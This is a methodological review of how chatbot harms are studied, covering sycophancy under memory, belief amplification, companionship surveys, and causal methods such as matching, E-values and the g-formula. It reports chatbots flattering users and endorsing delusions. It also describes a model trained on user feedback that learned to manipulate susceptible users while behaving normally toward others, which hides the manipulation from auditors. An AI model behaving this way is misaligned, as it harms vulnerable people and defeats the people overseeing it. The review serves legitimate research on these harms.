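A matching profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Another person's profile had little effect, so the increase did not come just from having a profile in the text. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase was only 2.42 points. The technical conversation on its own lowered agreement by 1.45 points, whereas Jain and colleagues had found that unrelated text raised it for some models. The two studies used mostly different models and different measures of agreement, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

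*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions, and memory lowered their scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Those scores don't measure sycophancy alone, because over three-quarters of the questions test whether the model repeats itself or brings up personal details for no reason. Scores on the sycophancy questions also fell. On questions containing a factual error, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the user dropped from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

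Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied agents that decide what to write down. In the tests, a user made a dubious claim in one chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept the agent's notes, and asked related questions in a new chat. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it had not.

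This comparison also has a self-selection problem, because the agents chose when to save. A claim convincing enough for an agent to save might have affected its later answers even without the note. An intervention on one model, MiniMax-M3, provides better evidence. When the researchers edited the saved notes, failures on questions in the claim's own domain fell by about six percentage points, for example from 36.3% to 30.3%. MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so if editing helped only in those runs, each saved note raised their failure rate by roughly 26 points. That is somewhat less than the raw gap of 32.5 points but still large. Newer models did better overall, with GPT-6-Sol failing in about 15% of runs in one agent framework and 13% in the other.

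### What models learn from ratings

Training on user ratings changes a model's weights for everyone, but the retrained model can still reply differently to different users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training a small open model on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom rewarded manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Such a model can treat a vulnerable person differently without any memory of her, because it can respond to cues in her messages. An auditor posing as an average user would therefore not see the manipulation.

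In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable replies varied across three public datasets in which people had chosen between replies. In all three, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. When users made moral claims that didn't, people on the public voting site Chatbot Arena still preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but annotators for the dataset Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

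Companies also use one language model to grade another's replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders that rewarded values such as supportiveness, and then with graders that rewarded the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of grader and 36.9% with the second. The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. Neither experiment looked for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because that would require comparing the trained model's replies to susceptible users with its replies to others.

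### The belief loop, link by link

Dohnány and colleagues call the loop described in the first section *bidirectional belief amplification* and trace it to tendencies in both the chatbot and the user. The chatbot supports a user's suspicion because training has made it agreeable and because it adapts to the conversation. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, and people tend to give extra weight to evidence for what they already believe. He may also grow attached to the chatbot and see less of the friends who would have disagreed with him. They predict that the loop will escalate faster in people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs on little evidence, and in people who are already isolated.

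The links from text to reply are the easiest to test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation between a chatbot and one of their vulnerable simulated users. They replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one and generated the reply again. The new reply was less concerning than one regenerated after the original message. In a second experiment, they kept the user's message, replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and continued the conversation. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, and the difference was still detectable after five turns. Because the paired conversations were identical up to the change, the change caused the difference.

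The link from the chatbot's reply to a human user's belief is much harder to test. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of them from a support group for people who believed that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then tried to predict each label from the earlier ones. Their predictions for users' messages improved when they included the chatbot's earlier messages as well as the user's own. A user's delusional message had a strong but brief association with the chatbot's replies, while the association from chatbot to user was weaker and lasted longer. The most persistent pattern was for chatbots to keep endorsing delusions once they had started.

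The loop would produce this pattern, but so could other processes. Suppose a man is becoming manic over several days, and the chatbot merely echoes him. The labels on his messages are imperfect (human raters agreed with only about two-thirds of the user messages flagged as delusional). Because the chatbot responds to everything he wrote, the label on its reply may add information about how ill he is. That label could then help predict his next message even if the reply had no effect on him. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the labels as error-free and can't rule out unmeasured confounders. The decisive experiment would deliberately expose people to chatbots that endorse delusions, which they consider unethical.

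### Holding the user fixed

Simulated users avoid the self-selection problem described earlier. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, another language model played 30 kinds of user, combining five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as permission to do something risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, so no chatbot could look worse because it attracted more vulnerable users. On a scale of concerning behaviour from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 did worst.

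The rule for playing the user was the same in every conversation, but the messages could differ. Simulated users deliberately tried to provoke unsafe replies, and the conversation stopped once they succeeded. The scores can therefore be used to rank chatbots under such pressure, but not to estimate how often an ordinary vulnerable user would receive unsafe replies.

Other simulations script the user's messages in advance. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios and ran them on four models. A language model judged that 37% of the replies it rated would make the user's situation worse. But the scripts followed clinical descriptions of how each condition progresses, so the simulated user deteriorates whatever the chatbot replies. The experiment therefore could not detect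 whether the replies affected the user.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues built bots that first watched the same videos as a real user, in the same order, so that YouTube had the same history for all of them. One bot then continued with the videos the user went on to watch, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a simple rule, such as always playing the next suggestion. On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan material than the bot that copied the user, especially when the user was a heavy consumer of it. This suggests that viewers' own preferences did more than the recommendations to keep them watching partisan videos.

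A similar experiment on a chatbot could load one user's history into two accounts, switch memory off in one, and continue chatting in both. This would be harder than on YouTube, where a bot only has to click, because researchers would need a rule for what this particular user would have written after a reply she never received.

Another drawback of starting from a real history is that the chatbot may have helped shape it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) describes a similar problem, *algorithmic confounding*. A recommendation system learns from what people choose, but its earlier recommendations have already influenced those choices, so the effects of its influence are treated as people's own tastes. In the paper's simulations, repeated training on such data made users' behaviour more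 alike without making them better off. The same can happen with a chatbot's memory. If the chatbot encouraged a man's suspicion in March, his profile in April may record it simply as something he believes. A researcher who gives two models that April profile can measure how each would treat him from then on. But the profile is partly a mediator, in the sense used in the first section, so holding it fixed removes the chatbot's effect on him in March from her comparison.

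Tests of replies measure only what the chatbot says, whatever they hold fixed, and not how it affects the user. In the earlier example of a chatbot that validates a false belief, such tests could measure how often it does so. They couldn't show that validation raises a vulnerable user's risk from 2% to 10%, because simulated users can't fall ill. Even the direction of the effect may be uncertain. Judges usually rate a reply as safer if it challenges a delusion, but Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting people's delusions is often ineffective. A reply that a judge marks down for being too gentle might keep someone talking long enough to accept help, or it might make them worse.

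### What a fresh account leaves out

An auditor who tests a chatbot from a new account sees how it replies to a user with no profile, past chats or custom instructions. Testing through the API usually removes even more. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that their results leave out the system prompts, safety filters and user memory of the finished products.

A test on a fresh account may be accurate for a user's first conversation but badly wrong for their five-hundredth. In MIST, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on moral questions about 1% of the time with no history and 41% of the time with Mem0's notes. Testing without history could also make a chatbot look less careful than it is. For example, a stored note that a user has bipolar disorder might make the chatbot more careful when she announces that she no longer needs sleep.

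Auditors could ask volunteers to enter test questions in their own long-running accounts, which Jain and colleagues think may give the most realistic estimates. But people who have kept the same chatbot for a year are largely those who liked how it treated them, so differences between old and new accounts would reflect both who stayed and how memory changes replies. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which new users get memory, as one trial with human participants has done.

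## Surveys and chat logs of people who chose to use chatbots

Evidence of harm has to come from studying people, and most of it so far comes from people who chose their own chatbot and used it as they liked. Researchers have surveyed them about their well-being, read some of their conversations and, in one study, followed the same people for a year.

### Who goes to a chatbot for company

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, they had to have used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. When asked for their main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their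 relationship with the chatbot in their own words.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, mostly Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Only about 12% had started for companionship. Entertainment and curiosity about the technology were much more common reasons, though many who started for these other reasons seem to have ended up with a companion.

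Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people also turn to general-purpose assistants for emotional support, often by accident, as when someone who wants help with a tense email starts complaining about the colleague. They cite a national survey in which about 25% of American users had turned to AI for emotional support. Lonely people were overrepresented in this group, but it included people from across the population.

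Zhang and colleagues asked participants how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. A user whose network was one standard deviation larger was about 3 percentage points less likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot. People with small networks were also more willing to tell the chatbot personal things, but they did not use it more intensively overall. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. The link with network size was weaker when the researchers identified companionship use from users' own descriptions, and it disappeared when they identified it from chat logs.

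### How companionship users fare

Users who named companionship as their main reason for using the app scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users with the same intensity of use. The gap between single people and people in relationships was about the same in that analysis (0.47). The two other measures of companionship were also associated with lower well-being. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being, but the intensity scale includes statements such as "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", so it partly measures enthusiasm.

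Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether companionship lowered well-being or unhappy people sought companionship. One of them was less cautious in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

One reason to doubt that reading is that the well-being score averages six questions, three of which ask about loneliness, social support and belonging. Anyone who went to a chatbot because they were lonely would score low on those three from the first day. Another is that the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.22 in a model that adjusted for network size, though that model also left out intensity, so network size may explain only part of the drop. Like poor sleep in the earlier example, network size could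 be a confounder or, if chatbot use leads people to lose friends, a mediator. The smaller figure is the better estimate only if network size is a confounder, which a single survey can't establish.

Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between chatbot use and loneliness. People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10, so session length accounts for about 1% of the variation in loneliness), but people who had more frequent sessions were not. The link with session length was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for personality, network size and problematic use (use that people struggle to control). But a further analysis suggested that longer sessions increase loneliness through problematic use, in which case adjusting for it removed part of any harm from the estimate.

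The same study sorted users into seven profiles. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, had long sessions and below-average loneliness. "Lonely moderate users", 14%, reported similarly problematic use but were much lonelier. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar use can lead to very different outcomes depending on the person. That is possible, but the two groups could also have differed in loneliness before they started using chatbots. The profiles also aren't sharply separated. The average silhouette score, the usual measure of fit, was slightly below zero, which means that participants tended to resemble members of a neighbouring profile at least as much as members of their own.

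Both surveys also missed everyone who had stopped using the chatbots. Zhang and colleagues' study excluded people who tried Character.AI for a week, felt worse and quit, as well as people who used it through a difficult period, recovered and deleted it.

### Whose conversations researchers read

Chat logs avoid some of the problems of self-report, but researchers outside chatbot companies depend on users to share them. Zhang and colleagues offered participants an extra $20 for their Character.AI logs, and 237 of the 1,131 (21%) agreed. Donors had to install a browser extension. They could choose which conversations to share, and they could remove sensitive passages.

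The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), compares donors with everyone else. Donors had used chatbots for longer, were more often single and disclosed more to the chatbot. They also had lower well-being, with each additional point associated with about 17% lower odds of donating. The supplement's text describes donors as using chatbots more intensively, but its table and caption show that they used them less intensively.

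The donated chats therefore over-represent unhappy people who confide in chatbots. Among conversations in which people disclosed a lot about themselves, 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. That figure describes what these donors chose to share, so it isn't an estimate of the rate across Character.AI.

To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman selection model*, which estimates how likely each participant was to donate and uses that estimate to adjust the analysis of those who did. Their donation equation included length of use, age, gender and relationship status, but not disclosure, intensity or well-being, all of which had predicted donation in their comparison. The method can allow for omitted factors, but it does so much more reliably if some variable affects donation and has no other connection with well-being, such as whether a participant already used the right browser.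 The donation equation has no such variable, since all of its variables also appear in the well-being equation, so the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the data.

OpenAI holds ChatGPT's logs, so it doesn't need users to donate them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for *affective cues*, such as users seeking support or the chatbot using pet names. They compared "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with a random sample of that mode's users.

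Power users' conversations contained more affective cues of every kind, in some cases more than twice as many. But even among about 6,000 power users, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never. The cues were concentrated in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. These people would have little effect on an average over the whole platform.

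Phang and colleagues also followed the power users over time. The share of conversations with affective cues stayed level or fell for most of them and rose for a minority. The falls are hard to interpret because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If that was also an unusually emotional time for them, we would expect some decline afterwards whatever ChatGPT did. The researchers write that they could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in users' lives caused the rises.

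OpenAI's data contained little information about users' well-being. Phang and colleagues gave both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but the groups answered most questions similarly. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. OpenAI therefore had millions of conversations without data on outcomes, while Zhang and colleagues measured outcomes for 1,131 people but had conversations from only a fifth of them.

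### Asking the same people four times

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 2,149 people completed at least one of the four surveys and 979 completed all of them. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the previous four months, for example for regular conversation or for advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

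Psychologists usually analyse such data with some form of *cross-lagged panel model*. It consists of two equations, one for each outcome:

loneliness now = a + b × loneliness last time + c × chatbot use last time + error

chatbot use now = a′ + b′ × chatbot use last time + c′ × loneliness last time + error

In the first equation, b reflects the tendency of people who were lonely in January to be lonely in May. The equation in effect compares people who were equally lonely in January but used chatbots to different extents, and c is positive if the heavier users are lonelier in May. The second equation in effect compares people who used chatbots equally in January, and c′ is positive if the lonelier ones use them more by May. The coefficients c and c′ are called "cross-lagged" because each relates one variable in January to the other in May.

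Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Hedrih adds that isolation, as measured by the single question, also predicted later chatbot use. If so, both measures provide evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use, but only the single question provides evidence of the reverse.

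In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026), Dunn explains the result by saying that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change it. This is plausible, but other results were possible, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

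Another three-wave study found partly opposite results. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026), students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey but more anxious in social situations. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using one often. The study of vocational students also disclaims any causal conclusion.

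### Differences that last and circumstances that change

Cross-lagged models can show effects that don't exist. Suppose a woman's loneliness is usually 7 out of 10 and a man's is usually 3. In January she has a good month and he has a bad one, and both score 5. By May each is back to normal. Suppose also that she uses a chatbot every day, as chronically lonely people may be more likely to do, and he never does. In the model, the two start out equally lonely and only the chatbot user becomes lonelier, so her increase can look like an effect of the chatbot even if the chatbot had nothing to do with it.

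The resulting error can be large. Suppose that half the variation in loneliness scores and half the variation in chatbot use come from the same permanent trait, that the rest is chance, and that loneliness and chatbot use don't affect each other. With both scores standardised, the model's estimates are c = 0.33 and c′ = 0.33, although both true values are zero. The estimates are the same if the chance half is measurement error, which is a reason to be wary of results that rest on a single question.

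Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, made this criticism and proposed a remedy, the *random-intercept* model. It splits each score into three parts:

score = group average + this person's usual difference from it + this person's deviation from her own usual level

The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the deviations. They test whether a person who uses a chatbot more than she usually does is later lonelier than she usually is, rather than whether heavier users are lonelier later. In the example above, the woman's usual 7 and the man's usual 3 drop out of the comparison. The model needs at least three waves of data to separate a person's usual level from a temporary one.

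Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, notes that the two versions of the model often give different results for the size, direction and even the sign of an effect. In *Beyond access* (2026), a study of older adults in China, for example, people who habitually used the internet for fewer purposes were also persistently more depressed. But once the random-intercept model had removed these lasting differences, a change in someone's internet use did not predict a later change in depression (coefficient −0.01).

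Not everyone accepts the random-intercept model as a remedy. Lucas argues against the older model in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (2023), but Hamaker reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (2023) that its defenders point to theories about longer-lasting differences between people. The dispute could matter for chatbot research because if a man's chatbot habit had made him lonelier before the first survey and kept him that way all year, the random-intercept model would subtract that harm as part of his usual level of loneliness.

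Neither version deals with circumstances that change during the study. Consider a woman whose husband dies in April (the figures are invented).

| | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings a week with a chatbot | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Loneliness (0–10) | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Suppose a woman has recently been bereaved. In May relatives are still visiting, but she can't sleep and has started talking to a chatbot at night. By September the visits have stopped. The bereavement caused both her chatbot use and her loneliness. But her chatbot use rose first and most of her loneliness came later, which is what we would expect if the chatbot had isolated her. Subtracting her usual levels of chatbot use and loneliness doesn't remove the effect of the bereavement, because it moved her away from those levels. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* (2025) points out more generally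 that the random-intercept model can't account for confounders that vary over time, so it can produce the same kind of false finding as the older model.

Folk and Dunn asked about several life events, including moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent, and Hedrih reports that none of them predicted a later increase in chatbot use. That makes these events less likely as an explanation. But a gradual change, such as a depression that builds over the summer, may not feel like an event to the person experiencing it.

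### Self-selection as a finding

The same studies are more reliable for describing who uses chatbots and for what. They can show that lonely people use a chatbot more without showing whether loneliness is the cause. Even if a bereavement made the woman above both lonely and a nightly user, the company's safety measures still have to work for someone who is lonely and uses the chatbot every night.

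The clearest example concerns ChatGPT's voice modes. Phang and colleagues analyzed about 400,000 conversations and found that most affective cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text in a trial, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues. They infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak instead of type. The trial's artificial conditions may also explain some of the difference between the two results. Still, a regulator who had seen only the platform data might have restricted the voice feature and left the same people having the same conversations by text.

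This kind of selection happens among users of the same product, so comparing products can't detect it. Character.AI's users include people who want a friend and people who want to write a fantasy story, and ChatGPT's include people who talk to it every night and people who ask it for recipes. None of these studies measured how vulnerable people were before they first used a chatbot, or compared that across products, so the shares of vulnerable users in the earlier examples are still invented. A company could start to measure the real shares by asking new users a few questions about loneliness and mental health when they sign up, before the chatbot can affect their answers.

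## Matching and statistical adjustment

Most researchers have no questionnaire from the day their subjects signed up. They can instead use whatever records exist to find non-users who resemble the users, then compare the two groups, a method called *matching*. In the earlier example of two equally dangerous products, matching would have removed the whole gap, because vulnerability was the only confounder and we knew who was vulnerable. With real users, how well matching works depends on how much of their vulnerability the records capture.

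### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied matching to public Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in posts in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025, and took this as a sign of active use. Each person's "treatment date" was the day of their first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums. The researchers compared what each person wrote on Reddit in the year before that date and the year after it.

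Yuan and colleagues used three control groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude; people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people from a film forum and a forum for cute pictures who had not posted about AI. The last group had no treatment dates, so the researchers gave them dates with the same distribution as the Replika users' dates. They argue that randomly assigning people to companion chatbots would be neither practical nor ethical, although *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did assign people to chat with Replika.

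It would be hopeless to look for two people who match on everything, because the researchers had measured each person's activity on Reddit, their use of 500 common words, the emotional tone of their writing, and how often they expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. A *propensity score* reduces all this to one number, the probability that someone with those characteristics is a Replika user:

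e(X) = P(Replika user | X)

If the model behind the scores is right, Replika users with a score of 0.3 will on average have the same measured characteristics as controls with a score of 0.3, though any two people with that score may have little in common. Yuan and colleagues divided the scores into 100 bands, dropped people with extreme scores, and kept the 70 bands that had at least five people from each group being compared. This left 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users.

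To check the match, they calculated the *standardized mean difference* for each characteristic, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest difference fell from 0.42 before matching to 0.23 afterwards, just under the 0.25 limit that researchers often use.

The study then used *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (controls after − controls before)

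If Replika users have always written more about loneliness than the controls, that gap appears in both years and cancels out. Each cell of the table below gives the difference-in-differences estimate, in percentage points of a person's posts. The figure in brackets is the relative difference between Replika users and matched controls, which the researchers calculated separately. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

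| Posts expressing | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58* (+91%*) | +0.58* (+106%*) | +0.44* (+63%*) |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39* (+52%*) | +0.95* (+28%*) | +0.61* (+38%*) |
| Depression | +1.28* (+6%*) | +1.83* (−5%) | +1.67* (+15%*) |
| Anxiety | +0.68* (+2%) | +0.28 (−20%*) | +0.54* (+10%) |

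An increase of 0.58 percentage points is about six more posts expressing loneliness in every thousand. The increases look far more alarming as percentages, presumably because such posts are rare. For anxiety, the two methods give differences from voice-assistant users in opposite directions.

Yuan and colleagues also list a change for each group. For loneliness, it is close to zero among Replika users (0.03) and negative in all three control groups (−0.30 to −0.47). They don't explain the units, but if these are changes from the year before to the year after, the estimated increase in loneliness comes mostly from the control groups writing less about it, while Replika users wrote about it roughly as much as before.

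### What else happened around that date

The treatment date is the day someone first posted in a Replika forum, which may not be the day they first used Replika. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one post that describes a companion who has been a wonderful presence over the past year, and another from someone who is losing friends and wonders whether Replika would help and be worth the money. If a woman used the app for a year before her first post, her "before" year is a year of Replika use, and the study measures what changed when she joined a forum. Any harm the app had already done is part of her baseline, and the researchers matched her to controls whose writing resembled hers after that harm.

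Joining the forum may also affect the measurements. Yuan and colleagues detected loneliness and suicidal thoughts with classifiers that look for characteristic words and phrases. They collected each person's whole posting history and don't mention excluding the Replika forums, where users talk about loneliness and companionship. By definition, these users had posted nothing there before the treatment date. A man who writes "my Replika got me through a lonely winter" might therefore count as lonelier than before he joined, even if he had the same feelings then but nowhere to post about them.

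The most serious problem is that people may start using a companion because something has just gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues note that grief is a common reason for adopting one, and many of the 18 users they interviewed had started during a lonely period. Suppose a bereavement typically comes three weeks before the first post and doubles a person's lonely posts for six months. Three of those 26 weeks fall in the year before the first post and 23 in the year after, so lonely posts would rise by 36% from one year to the next even if Replika had no effect.

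Difference-in-differences relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without the exposure both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Yuan and colleagues checked this with smoothed curves for the year before the date and saw no systematic divergence. A rise in the last three weeks is easy to miss on such a curve. The assumption is also about what would have happened in the following year without Replika, which the curves can't show.

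Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) worked out in *Selection and parallel trends* which kinds of self-selection are compatible with parallel trends. If researchers will not rule out any kind, they must assume that everyone's outcome would have changed by the same amount without the exposure, which is implausible for loneliness. If people join because of lasting traits, those traits need only affect loneliness equally in both years. The condition is stricter if people join because of how they feel at the time. Someone who is unusually lonely at sign-up must be expected to stay just as unusually lonely without the app. But many people recover from a bad month. Replika would look better than it is if they joined at their lowest point, and worse if their troubles were still building.

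### Testing matching against experiments

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out unmeasured confounders such as life events. Researchers can estimate how much such confounders bias matching by using it to study an effect already measured in a randomized experiment and comparing the two results.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested statistical adjustment against 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Without using the randomized control groups, the researchers compared people who saw an advertisement with people in its target audience who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics. For outcomes such as purchases, the median effect in the experiments was an increase of 5%. Dividing people into bands by propensity score, the method in the Replika study, gave 64%, and a newer machine-learning method gave 24%. The researchers blame the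 data more than the methods, because Facebook's system decides who sees an advertisement partly from information about that moment, which Facebook doesn't usually keep.

Matching did much better in Eckles and Bakshy (2017), *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. They asked whether seeing a friend share a link on Facebook makes people share it too. A simple comparison overstated the effect by 320%, and adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex hardly helped. But adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the error, and adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%.

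Chatbot harms probably resemble the advertising case more than the link-sharing case. People share links often, so their past sharing is a good guide to what they would share anyway. But a first psychotic episode has no earlier instance to adjust for, and Eckles and Bakshy urge caution about rare or new behaviours. Whether someone downloads a companion app at 2 a.m. may also depend on the state they are in that night, which no record captures.

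### How strong the hidden vulnerability would have to be

Researchers can't measure a confounder they have no data on, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe a confounder by two ratios: how many times more common it is in one group than in the other, and how many times it multiplies the risk of harm. If these are R₁ and R₂, the confounder can inflate a risk ratio by at most

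B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

The *E-value* is the strength at which a confounder with two equal ratios could just explain away the whole result. Setting both ratios to E and B to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and therefore

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones. The E-value is 7.2. Smoking might explain part of the gap, but its associations with both formula feeding and these deaths would have to be implausibly strong to explain all of it.

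In the two-product example, A's harm rate was 2.8 times B's, which gives an E-value of about 5.0. Vulnerability can easily account for that difference. Vulnerable people were eight times as common among A's users (40% against 5%) and eight times as likely as other users to come to harm (4% against 0.5%), and a confounder that strong can inflate a risk ratio by up to 64/15, or about 4.3. An E-value of 5.0 would be reassuring in many fields, and a ratio of eight would be extraordinary for most confounders, but it is less surprising when one company markets its product to lonely people and the other sells a tool for writing emails.

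The Replika study reports no E-values. If we treat its relative differences as risk ratios, which is only roughly right, the E-values are 2.6 to 3.5 for loneliness and 1.9 to 2.4 for suicidal thoughts. Recent losses could explain the smallest of these results if they were twice as common among new Replika posters as among matched controls and doubled how often people wrote about suicide.

A confounder stronger than the E-value may still be too rare to explain the result. If only 0.8% of A's users and 0.1% of B's were vulnerable, both ratios would still be eight, but A's harm rate would be only 5% higher than B's. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* shows that in some studies no confounder of a given strength could produce as much bias as the formula allows. The E-value also depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for, because it is the strength a hidden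 confounder would need beyond the measured ones. It covers only confounding, so a high E-value wouldn't protect against the Replika classifiers mistaking talk about companions for loneliness.

### Conversations that are both cause and effect

So far the exposure has been a single event, such as starting to use Replika. With a personalized chatbot, the exposure is a long series of replies. Earlier replies affect the user's messages, which then affect later replies. This creates a problem even if researchers have measured everything.

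Suppose that 2,000 people each tell a chatbot about a suspicion. In spring, the chatbot validates the suspicions of 1,000 people and questions those of the other 1,000, regardless of how ill they are. By June, 600 of the first group and 200 of the second strongly believe their suspicions. Over the summer, the chatbot adapts to its users and validates the suspicions of 75% of the strong believers but only 25% of the others. The table leaves out the 800 people who got one kind of reply in spring and the other in summer. The numbers are invented.

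| Replies in both seasons | Belief in June | Users | Harmed by autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating | Strong | 450 | 72 (16%) |
| Validating | Weak | 100 | 6 (6%) |
| Questioning | Strong | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| Questioning | Weak | 600 | 12 (2%) |

In a simple comparison, 78 of the 550 users who got validation throughout came to harm (14.2%), as did 18 of the 650 who got questions throughout (2.8%). The gap of 11.4 points is larger than the effect of validation, because over the summer the chatbot gave most of its validation to people who were already in danger.

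Comparing people whose beliefs were equally strong in June underestimates the harm from validation. The gap is 4 points in both cases, 16% against 12% and 6% against 2%. Validation in spring caused harm by strengthening people's beliefs, and this comparison removes that harm from the estimate. June belief is a confounder for the summer replies and a mediator for the spring replies, so researchers get a wrong estimate whether they ignore it or include it in an ordinary regression.

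James Robins's *g-formula* solves this by asking what would have happened if the chatbot had treated everyone the same way in both seasons. It takes the risk at each level of June belief and weights it by how common that level was after the same kind of spring replies:

risk if always validating = 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 6% = 12%

risk if always questioning = 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%

The effect is 8 points. Half of it comes from the summer replies and half from the stronger beliefs that the spring replies produced.

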